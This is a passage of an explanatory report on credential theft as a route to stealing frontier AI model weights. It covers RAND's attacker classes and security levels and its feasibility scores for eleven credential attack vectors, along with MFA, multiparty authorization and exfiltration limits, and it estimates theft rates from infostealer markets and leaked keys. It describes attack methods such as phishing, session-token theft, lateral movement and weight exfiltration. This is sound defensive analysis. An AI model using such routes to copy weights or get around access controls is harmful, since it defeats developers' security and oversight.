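# Credential theft and weak access control in threat models for frontier model weights

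## What is protected, and how a login can lead to it

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. Training one takes data and a very large amount of computing, and produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Developers therefore plan their security around a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might attack, by which routes, how likely they are to succeed, and what would stop them. Some routes require rare skills, such as finding a software flaw that nobody else knows of. In credential theft, which requires far less skill, the attacker obtains something that the developer's systems accept as proof of identity, such as a password, and logs in as an employee would.

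Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists in security and AI for the report.

### The weights and their copies

RAND puts weights ahead of training data and source code largely because all the costly inputs end up in them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights skips that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout in which the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file itself. These prices are more than two years old, but training a model costs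 so much more than running one that newer figures would hardly change the argument.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen research idea helps only a thief who also has the hardware, data and engineers to act on it. Someone who steals the weights, by contrast, can immediately run the model or train it further, with no research of their own.

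The developer also cannot take the file back. When a paying customer misuses a model, the developer can close the account, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the customer only sends requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets outside programs use a service). A stolen copy runs on someone else's machine. Changing every password in the company cuts off the thief's access but does not remove the copy, which can be duplicated without loss. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its day. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

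The law might help a little. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in a report on openly released weights that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, since large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. That should worry a criminal who has to rent hardware, but not a state that has its own.

RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect the weights:

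- the training cluster, which also saves checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune finished models, that is, train them further for some purpose, and run experiments on them
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the inference servers behind the public API, which load the weights in order to answer customers
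- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

Weights can also sit in unplanned copies, and RAND mentions backups, researchers' local copies, leftover checkpoints, and temporary copies that somebody meant to delete. Uber lost user data this way when attackers found records in database backups kept in a less secure, non-production environment. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects the weights to move to data centres. Each stray copy adds to the accounts that lead to the weights, often without the security team's knowledge.

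### Classes of attacker and levels of security

How well a developer must guard the file depends on who might try to steal it. RAND sorts attacks into numbered classes by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with the security level (SL) of the same number.

| | Operational capacity: who attacks | Security level: what the defence achieves |
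|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state-level institutions |
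| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND deliberately made the wording in the right-hand column weaker towards the bottom. In 2024 it considered SL5, the top level, unachievable. The scale is still in use, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents a first revision of a standard for that level. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that a system at that level would probably need. Each list includes everything on the lists for lower levels. RAND did not offer the benchmarks as a compliance standard.

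Credential theft is hard to place on this scale. By definition, the outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start with no access to the organisation, but a stolen login gives them some. To the developer's systems, a small-time criminal with a researcher's working login looks like the researcher, and RAND places insiders in OC3, beyond what SL2 is meant to stop. A developer that has prepared only for opportunists may therefore face an attacker with an opportunist's resources and close to an insider's access.

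### Kinds of credential, and what they open

Passwords are the most familiar credentials, and a stolen one works until someone changes it or a further check blocks the login. After a user logs in, the server gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token may be able to continue the session without knowing the password. Programs identify themselves with API keys, which are long strings sent with each request. An SSH key is a private file that lets its holder open a command line on a remote server, and a certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key, normally with an expiry date. RAND also counts encryption keys as credentials, and a developer that encrypts its stored weights still has to guard the key that decrypts them.

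Someone using a credential to reach a file must pass two separate checks. Authentication verifies that the person or program logging in is who or what it claims to be. Authorization determines what that account may then read, change or copy. A thief with a valid credential has passed all or part of the first check, and the damage then depends on the second. In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor. They then used the contractor's genuine access to Target's network, which extended well beyond what its work required, to reach systems that held customer data.

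The usual remedy is least privilege, which gives every account only the permissions its work needs. RAND already asks for this at SL1, with a few predefined roles such as engineering or human resources. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change teams and projects end, so at SL2 RAND wants the security team to track who and what can reach each resource and to frequently remove access that is no longer needed.

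Multifactor authentication (MFA) strengthens the first check by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. Its three main forms differ in what a thief has to do to bypass them.

With a text code, the service sends a short number to the user's phone and the user types it in. A fake login page can capture the code and relay it to the real site within seconds. An attacker can also persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, which is called SIM swapping.

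An authentication app does not rely on the phone company. It either shows a code that changes about every 30 seconds or asks the user to tap to approve the login. A fake login page can still relay the code to the real one, and users sometimes approve logins they did not start, particularly when a caller claiming to be from the IT department tells them to.

A hardware key that follows the FIDO (Fast Identity Online) standard holds a separate secret for each site, and the secret never leaves the device. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site the user is actually visiting, and the key signs the result. If that address belongs to a fake site, the genuine site rejects the signature, so the attacker can't log in by relaying it. Security specialists call this phishing-resistant MFA.

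RAND's SL1 benchmark accepts text codes and apps for MFA. Its SL2 benchmark requires hardware keys for any direct access to the weights or to code that can access them. The user must use the key again for each action, or at least for any action that comes more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after the last proof. This is because ordinary MFA checks the user only at login, so it doesn't stop a thief who copies the session token afterwards. MFA also protects an account only if every way into it requires the second proof, including the procedure for people who have lost their key.

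### People and machine identities with access

Most users of a frontier model have no access to its weights. Someone who steals a customer's API key can only query the model, as the customer does. The accounts that can lead to the weights belong to the developer's staff and software, and sometimes to its suppliers.

Researchers who fine-tune a model, or who study its inner workings (interpretability research), often work on the weights directly. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives them full access. Engineers who maintain the training clusters and inference servers can commonly reach the storage that holds the weights, as can the administrators who manage it. A few people have "break glass" access, which overrides the normal controls in an emergency or for legal and compliance work. RAND's interviewees had seen such access even in systems with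 several layers of defence. It particularly worried RAND because it bypasses many of those defences and because some of the departments that hold it, such as legal, are not especially technical.

How many people should have access is disputed. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces could ease the conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's aim of limiting how many people can access weights on their own authority. The approach is to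 build interfaces through which researchers can do their ordinary work, then harden those interfaces.

Software needs access to the weights too. A training job writes checkpoints and reads them back after a crash. An inference server loads the weights when it starts, a backup process copies them on a schedule, and an AI agent that runs experiments may hold much the same permissions as the researcher who launched it. Each of these has a machine identity, which is an account or key for a program rather than a person. A program can't touch a hardware key to confirm a login, so the developer has to rely on keeping the program's credential secret, limiting what it can access and replacing it often.

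### The four quantities

To estimate how likely this route is to end in theft, a developer needs four quantities, which follow the order of the attack.

An estimate of the risk starts with the rate of credential theft, measured in thefts per account per year. The next input is the share of stolen credentials that work. Many do not, because the password has changed, the session has expired, or the system requires a second form of authentication that the thief cannot supply.

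The third quantity is how often an intruder who has logged in reaches the weights. If the account has permission to read them, reaching them may take minutes. Otherwise, the intruder must move from that account or machine to others inside the company, which security staff call lateral movement, and may never reach the weights.

The last question is how often the copying finishes before somebody notices. The size of the file helps the defender, since large transfers take time and stand out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this step using the copying time and a fixed daily chance of detection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to slow covert copying, so that it takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

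Each of the last three quantities is a chance given that the step before it has succeeded. This is easy to get wrong when the figures come from different sources. If the theft rate counts every old password in a criminal's collection, the share that works must be calculated over the same passwords, or the estimate will be far too high. A group that can get past a hardware key is probably also better than most at moving through a network unnoticed, so a chance averaged over all intruders would understate what that group can do.

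The example developer is an invented company used to show the method. It has 3,000 accounts, of which 150 can reach the weights, and its weight file is 2 terabytes. These numbers are made up and are not estimates for any real developer, but they are not far-fetched. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as reaching terabytes, and 150 accounts, if each belongs to a different person, is more than RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow for any single kind of access. The other 2,850 accounts cannot open the file, but an intruder can start from any of them.

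## How RAND's threat model scores credential attacks

A developer that has not measured these four quantities can start from expert judgment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the OC and SL scales, scores the feasibility of 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Eleven of the 38 concern credentials or the systems that check them.

### How the team arrived at the scores

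RAND's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Four others had formerly worked at such companies. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats.

The team used the interviews and the literature to compile a list of attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a method if they had found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The final list has nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins.

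The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes of attacker. The team showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each final score is the team's rounded judgment of the central opinion rather than a calculated average. The team disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

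Under this procedure, an expert who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it or had no view, and the published table does not show how many experts were behind each score or how much their answers varied. Nevo and colleagues report in general terms that opinions varied relatively little on digital attacks, which include all eleven vectors discussed here, and converged more for OC1 to OC3 than for state attackers. The scores for criminals who steal credentials are therefore probably among the least disputed in the table.

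### What a score measures

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40 to 60 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

The score is the chance that one operation succeeds against one target, an average technology company with SL1 protections. To succeed, the attacker must get closer to the weights but does not have to reach them. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not count unless the attacker can get from there to something that leads towards the weights. The score also combines three conditions: the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to bear the cost and risk.

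A single score for a credential attack covers the theft of the credential, the chance that the credential works, and some of the steps between the first login and the weights. A developer who multiplied the score by a separate estimate of the share of stolen credentials that work would count that chance twice.

It is less clear which attacker the score describes. Nevo and colleagues refer to an arbitrary attacker from the class in the note under their table, but in their longer explanation they say the scores represent whichever member is most capable of the attack. This matters most for OC3, which combines criminal syndicates with insiders. An insider starts with a valid account, so a high OC3 score for extending one's access may reflect the ability of insiders more than that of outside criminals.

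SL1 already includes MFA for every device and account with sensitive access. A developer without MFA is therefore less secure than the company the experts had in mind, and attackers would succeed against it more often than the scores indicate. The table doesn't show how much more often, because nobody scored a company without MFA. The difference is probably largest for guessed passwords, since MFA can stop simple guessing schemes outright.

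Nevo and colleagues point out that repeated attempts raise the total chance of success. If one operation succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 15 percent, which would score 1, ten operations give about an 80 percent chance. But attempts on the same company are not fully independent. If 15 percent of companies have a certain weakness and every attacker who looks for it finds it, ten attempts on one company have the same 15 percent chance as a single attempt. The score combines the state of the target with the skill of the attacker, so a developer can't use it to determine where between 15 and 80 percent the true figure lies.

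### Eleven ways past the login

| Category | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Guessing and cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Encryption or authentication flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
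| | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Code vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secret material behind a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the security system | Wrong configuration or policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The four vectors in the first category abuse credentials that the company issued. One is social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping the attacker. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber with targeted phishing messages and used more social engineering to get past an authentication app. The stolen login gave the attacker access to a security console that could run code on other machines.

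Guessing passwords takes less contact with the victim. The worm in the 2014 attack on Sony guessed the passwords for file-sharing connections. An attacker can automate such guessing for at most a few dollars per attack. Nevo and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6 percent of all passwords were among the 1,000 most common.

Organizations sometimes expose their own credentials. Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after leaving credentials in public code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. About 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved there contain an unprotected secret such as a password or API key.

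The fourth vector, expanding illegitimate access, starts from a foothold or an earlier leak. In 2012, attackers accessed Dropbox users' credentials with a password that a Dropbox employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had itself been breached. Nevo and colleagues put buying leaked credentials under this vector, but they also mention reused passwords under exposed credentials. A count of logins for sale on criminal markets therefore does not match any single row of the table.

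Attacks in the second category target the systems that issue and check credentials. During the SolarWinds breach, the intruders forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud to get into the affected organisations' cloud resources. Changing a user's password does little against an attacker who can produce valid tokens. The CIA and German intelligence created an intentional backdoor when they had Crypto AG, an encryption device maker they secretly owned, weaken its encryption.

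Programming errors can also undermine access control. Many allow privilege escalation, in which a user gains permissions beyond the few they were given. *The Cuckoo's Egg* recounts a famous early case. The last vector in this category is the theft of a secret that a whole protocol depends on. In 2011, for example, attackers breached DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The attackers produced false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

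In the third category, the attacker bypasses the main defences. Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave its holders more permissions than intended. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept the personal data of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop that a thief stole. Attackers can also use less secure ways to log in, such as password resets, emergency access, and older services that nobody has shut down. Attackers got into the software company Citrix through IMAP, a protocol for reading email, by trying common passwords on many accounts.

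Less capable attackers do best with the methods that need the least technical skill. RAND estimates that a lone professional (OC2) has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with social engineering, but no more than a 20 percent chance with any of the four attacks on access control. The advantage of states (OC4) over OC3 attackers is largest for stray copies of the weights, where the score rises from 3 to 5.

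All these scores date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked social engineering and password guessing as attacks that could change very rapidly, and noted that language models were already automating targeted phishing. The scores for these two vectors therefore most need updating.

### From scores to controls

As a starting rule, the team assigned each measure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters. Under this rule, defences against six of the eleven vectors start at SL1: the four credential attacks, wrong configuration and stray copies. Defences against four more start at SL3: encryption flaws, code vulnerabilities, stolen protocol secrets and less secure logins. Defences against intentional backdoors start at SL4, and none start at SL2.

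The benchmark first requires hardware keys at SL2, but a strict reading of the rule would put phishing-resistant MFA at SL1, because amateurs already score 3 on social engineering. Nevo and colleagues also warn that slightly more advanced social engineering defeats the most common forms of MFA. They may have chosen SL2 because of cost, since SL1 consists largely of standard products and stricter settings. That would be a reasonable consideration, though the scores do not measure cost.

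The same pattern holds for stray copies of the weights. Amateurs score 2 on them, but SL1 allows some weights to be stored outside the cloud provider's data centres. SL2 restricts weights to servers, and SL3 adds central control over the number of copies.

Some of the experts' advice was not tied to a particular vector. SL3 requires two independent layers of security and SL4 requires four, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware while a program works on it. The team doubted that the technology was ready for use on AI chips, but included it because the experts agreed overwhelmingly on its importance. Nevo and colleagues describe the benchmarks as the result of repeated consultation, so a developer should not cite the scores as proof that a control belongs at a particular level.

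The threshold is also open to question. An attack with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1, so no defence against it is required at that level. That may be acceptable for a company that expects one such attack, but it is a poor basis for planning if the company expects dozens, especially when a single success would put the weights permanently out of its control.

### Authentication from SL1 to SL4

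At SL1, the benchmark combines MFA with passwords that are typically at least eight characters long. It also includes single sign-on, which sends users through one central login, leaving fewer logins to attack. The company logs which account accessed the weights and when.

SL2 requires hardware keys for sensitive actions. Staff can perform these actions only from the internal network or through a VPN, an encrypted connection into that network. The company records each one in a log that nobody can edit. Passwords must have at least 60 bits of entropy, which makes them as hard to guess as the results of 60 coin tosses. The security team also sends phishing messages to colleagues to find out who needs more training.

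These measures mostly make it harder to log in as somebody else. At SL3, the team assumes that an attacker may already have unexpected access, and many of the new measures limit what someone can do with a single login. Nevo and colleagues observe that defences against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as insiders, such as credential thieves.

The main example is multiparty authorization, which requires at least two people to approve a change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve a full copy of the weights. A thief with one login then has to steal another or deceive a colleague. To prevent people from bypassing the rule, the benchmark bans both features that force a change through and direct access to the underlying files. Permissions expire unless somebody renews them, and security staff review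 sensitive actions before they take effect.

SL3 also restricts how much data an authorised user can take out. One option lets researchers run any code on the weights, but limits each account to 1 gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of accounts at, for example, 50. At that rate, a thief would need 2,000 months to extract the example developer's 2-terabyte file with one researcher's login, or 40 months with all 50.

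Even that may overstate the protection, because a compressed or partial copy can still be useful. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. The thief with 50 logins would then need only four months. They also suggest a total limit of 1 percent of the weights a year, here 20 gigabytes. The 50 accounts could reach that limit in 12 days if they used their full quotas, so a developer would have to choose between the two limits or make the quotas much smaller.

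An attacker who controls two employees' accounts can get around multiparty authorization by proposing a change with one and approving it with the other. SL4 therefore requires changes to the code that controls access to the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice and block them. It also requires randomly generated passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of entropy, and automatic checks on every device before it can join the network, so an attacker needs more than a valid credential.

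### Other expert estimates

In 2026, RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors against these insights and defined five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the protection of the weights, and a company may choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

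The two assessments differ most strikingly on human intelligence. In the 2024 table, all five vectors in this category, which includes bribery and extortion, score 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Participants in the 2026 study rated human intelligence threats, together with weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Both assessments could be right even if attackers haven't improved, because an employee can reveal a research idea in a conversation or a conference talk, sometimes without noticing, but can't pass on terabytes of weights that way.

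A feasibility score applies to a particular asset, so a developer should not reuse it for another. A stolen login that is harmless to one asset can be a serious threat to another. At the example developer, 2,850 of the 3,000 accounts cannot open the weight file, but many could presumably open design documents or internal messages. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization, the division of knowledge among separate groups, their central principle.

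The security forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development published in 2025, drew partly on polls of security professionals. Polls can show how widely professionals hold a view, but if most respondents learned about attacks from the same public incidents, their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

### Scores against measured rates

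Expert judgment is most useful where there are few incidents to count. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A rate calculated from detected incidents would be too low for these attackers, and people with inside knowledge can partly correct it. However, the experts also disagreed most about state attackers. They agree more about ordinary credential theft, but their scores are less necessary there because there are more incidents to count.

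Password guessing has the lowest scores of the four credential attacks, with a 2 for both OC1 and OC2. Yet according to Google Cloud, which Nevo and colleagues cite, weak passwords account for nearly half of all security incidents on its customers' accounts. Guessing takes so little effort that attackers can try it on a mass scale, so it can cause a large share of incidents even if it usually fails. Google's customers may also have weaker logins than the company in RAND's table. But a developer that prioritized its risks by score alone would rank password guessing too low.

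The second figure comes from the security company Barracuda, which found that targeted phishing had compromised accounts at one in five of the organisations it surveyed in 2021. RAND's score for social engineering by amateurs implies a 40 to 60 percent chance of success per operation. If every organisation in the survey had faced one comparable operation that year, the score would predict at least twice as many victims. The organisations may have missed some compromises, and many may have faced only careless mass mailings, which are easier to resist than an attacker who spends several days on one company. The score may also be too high. Nobody can decide between these explanations without knowing the number and seriousness of the attempts.

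The scale is also too coarse for a well-defended company. Once a developer uses hardware keys and multiparty authorization, the chance that a stolen login leads to the weights may be 10 percent or 0.01 percent. Both would score 1, but the developer needs to know the difference to decide whether further spending makes sense. The published scores also do not apply to such a company, because they assume a target at SL1.

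Most importantly, a score doesn't include the number of attempts per year. Suppose the example developer has only SL1 protections and accepts RAND's estimate that social engineering by a lone professional has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. If one such attacker tries once every five years, the developer should expect 0.12 to 0.16 successful operations a year. If ten such attackers each try once a year, it should expect six to eight, which is 50 times as many, even though the score is the same.

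## Estimating the rate of credential theft from criminal markets

RAND's scores don't include how often attackers try, so a developer has to find that number elsewhere. For stolen credentials, it can start with criminal markets, where thieves sell logins in bulk and security companies count them. The published counts run into the billions, but the developer needs to estimate the much smaller number of working credentials to its own systems that thieves obtain in a year. For a company with a few thousand accounts, that could be six or none.

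### From an infected laptop to a buyer

Much of the trade begins with an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from the device it infects. Victims often install it themselves. Okta (2026), a company that sells login systems, describes a user in Israel who had downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. Other victims land on a fake CAPTCHA page and follow its instructions to paste a command into their terminal, and the command downloads the malware.

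Criminals can rent infostealers by subscription, so they don't need to be able to write the malware they spread. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about criminal forums and markets, names Vidar, StealC and Lumma as the families on the most devices in the first half of 2026. An infostealer collects what it finds on each machine into a bundle called a log, which may contain passwords saved in a browser, session cookies, and API keys from configuration files.

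Sellers offer logs on forums and Telegram, often by weekly or monthly subscription. According to Okta, they have so many that they give some away as samples. Buyers use software to search the logs for accounts at a chosen service. They can therefore easily find a login to an AI developer's network among thousands of shopping and gaming passwords, even if the thief who collected it has never heard of the company.

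The infected machine need not belong to the company. A year before its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which combines cases from almost a hundred organisations, Verizon found that employees' personal devices fairly often held company logins. Antivirus and similar tools give only partial protection. SpyCloud, which recovers stolen credentials from criminals and sells warnings to the companies concerned, reports in *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) that 40 percent of the infections it recorded in 2025 were on devices that had such tools.

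Some logs go to initial access brokers, criminals who sell working access to an organisation's network. Their customers include ransomware groups, which lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Verizon found that brokers typically charged about $700 for access through an ordinary user's account (1,008 offers) and about $1,300 for access through an administrator's account (453 offers). VPN connections made up 44 percent of the offers, followed by remote desktop software.

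RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has up to $1,000 to spend. At these prices, an amateur could buy a login they would have little chance of stealing themselves. But these prices are for organisations in general. A broker who knew that a login led to a frontier AI developer would probably ask for much more, or sell it privately. The number of brokers' offers is also not a count of stolen credentials, because some of the offers in Verizon's sample relied on old software flaws.

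### The published totals

The most quoted figures for 2025, 11.1 million infected machines and 3.3 billion stolen credentials and cloud tokens, come from Flashpoint's *Navigating 2026’s Converged Threats* (2026). SpyCloud counted 13.2 million infections in the same year but, as TechRound reported, only 642.4 million credentials from them.

| Company | Period | Infected machines | Credentials | Credentials per machine |
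|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | 2025 | 11.1 million | 3.3 billion | 297 |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | 7.4 million | 1.7 billion | 230 |
| SpyCloud | 2025 | 13.2 million | 642 million | 49 |

The two companies report similar numbers of infected machines, but Flashpoint reports about five times as many credentials, probably because they count different things. Flashpoint includes cloud tokens, and some of its credentials may come from sources other than infostealers. Security Management's *3.2 Billion Credentials Compromised in 2024 as Cybercriminals Adopt More Infostealers* (2025) reported that infostealers supplied 75 percent of Flashpoint's total for 2024. If the same share held in 2025, Flashpoint's figure would be about 223 credentials per machine, still more than four times SpyCloud's. Duplicates could explain much of the remaining gap, since Flashpoint describes the 7.4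 million machines as unique but not the credentials.

Claims about growth are even less reliable. Security Management's *1.8 Billion Credentials Stolen in the First Half of 2025* (2025) repeated Flashpoint's finding of an 800 percent increase. Yet Flashpoint's yearly totals rose only from 3.2 billion in 2024 to 3.3 billion in 2025, and its count for the first half of 2026 is slightly lower than for the same period in 2025. A ninefold jump within such flat totals suggests that Flashpoint's collection changed more than the amount of theft did. Criminals resell and repackage old data, so a collector that obtains a large archive in March records a jump that month, even if the thefts took place over several years.

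The companies that publish these totals also sell protection against the threat they measure. Flashpoint concludes that stolen identities have replaced technical exploits as the main way into companies. Verizon, which counts breaches instead of credentials, found the opposite in its latest data. Attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13 percent. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), credentials had ranked first in every earlier edition of the 19-year-old study.

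The 13 percent figure understates the role of credentials. It covers only the first step into a network, and Verizon counts phishing (16 percent) separately, although phishing often yields a password. SpyCloud points out that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39 percent of the breaches. The figure is also a share of breaches rather than a rate, so it would fall if software exploits multiplied while credential theft continued at the same pace, even though a developer's risk from credential theft would not.

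### What one batch of logs contained

A single batch of logs shows better than the totals what thieves actually hold. Okta analysed one that a seller released free of charge on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It held 7 gigabytes of data in 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, from 162 countries. Okta searched for session tokens from AI companies and from the large technology companies that offer AI services, and checked how many had not expired on the day of release. Five of the ten providers it listed were:

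| Provider | Unique session tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

Over all ten providers, 11,693 of 13,598 tokens, or 86 percent, had not expired. Without Google's tokens, which dominate that average, the share drops to 66 percent. It ranges from 29 to 94 percent across providers, probably because some services let sessions last longer than others. A developer should therefore base its estimate on its own session lifetimes rather than the average.

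Okta also looked for JSON web tokens, which are signed data specifying what a user may do and often when the permission ends. Among 44,791 of these, it identified 555 that were probably for logging in to AI services. It found another 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most from OpenAI. Across both formats, 1,843 tokens had not expired. Most of the signed tokens lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but an infostealer can also copy a longer-lived refresh token, which an attacker can use to get new ones.

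An unexpired token may not work, because the user may have logged out or the service may accept connections only from approved addresses. Okta had a stronger test for API keys, because its scanning software reported which ones were still valid. It found 24 valid keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, which means at most one machine in 245 had one.

These are almost certainly customers' accounts, which do not lead to the weights even if a stolen session gets the thief past MFA. The figures for Google and Microsoft combine private and business accounts, so they don't show how many led into a company. Okta saw no stolen sessions for its own login service, which companies use for their staff. Perhaps few of the 5,871 machines had been used for work at Okta's customers, or perhaps the seller had removed the valuable business logins before giving the rest away.

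### Keys in code

Programmers also leak credentials by saving them in code that anyone can read. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and certificates in public code on GitHub in 2025, of which 1.28 million were for AI services. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, calls the 34 percent increase over 2024 the largest it has recorded. But the number of commits (saved changes) grew by 43 percent, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent.

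About 1.5 percent of public commits contained a secret, nearly three times the 0.55 percent that RAND cited in 2024. Some of the difference may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025. AI coding tools may also have contributed. Over the year, 3.2 percent of commits written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets, although by December the rate had dropped to that of human programmers.

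The *Exposure Report*, a late 2025 study by the cloud security company Wiz, is more relevant because it covers AI companies. Wiz searched for leaks from the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. It checked each company's official code, along with deleted copies, old versions and employees' personal projects. It found at least one verified secret from 65 percent of the companies, including one that had no public code and 14 members on GitHub.

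In one case, a token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 of a company's private models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anyone who found that token could have reached the models without moving through the company's network. Other keys exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz reported that almost half of its warnings to companies did not arrive or got no answer, so some of these secrets may have kept working after Wiz found them.

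The 65 percent covers each company's whole history on GitHub, so it is not a yearly rate. If leaks occurred independently and at the same average rate at every company, 65 percent of companies having at least one leak would imply an average of 1.05 leaks per company, since 1 − e^(−1.05) is 0.65. That would be 0.21 a year over five years of history, or half that over ten. The real average is probably higher, because a company that leaks one key often leaks several. A leak also doesn't prove a theft. Wiz's researchers looked hard in unusual places, and nobody knows how many of the secrets criminals had found first.

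### From a count to a yearly rate

To get a rate from such data, a developer takes a year's records that mention its name or web addresses and discards most of them. It removes duplicates, keeps the credentials that belong to its own accounts, and keeps those that still work. It then divides by the number of accounts and the number of years:

*r* = (*N* × *d* × *o* × *v*) / (*A* × *T*)

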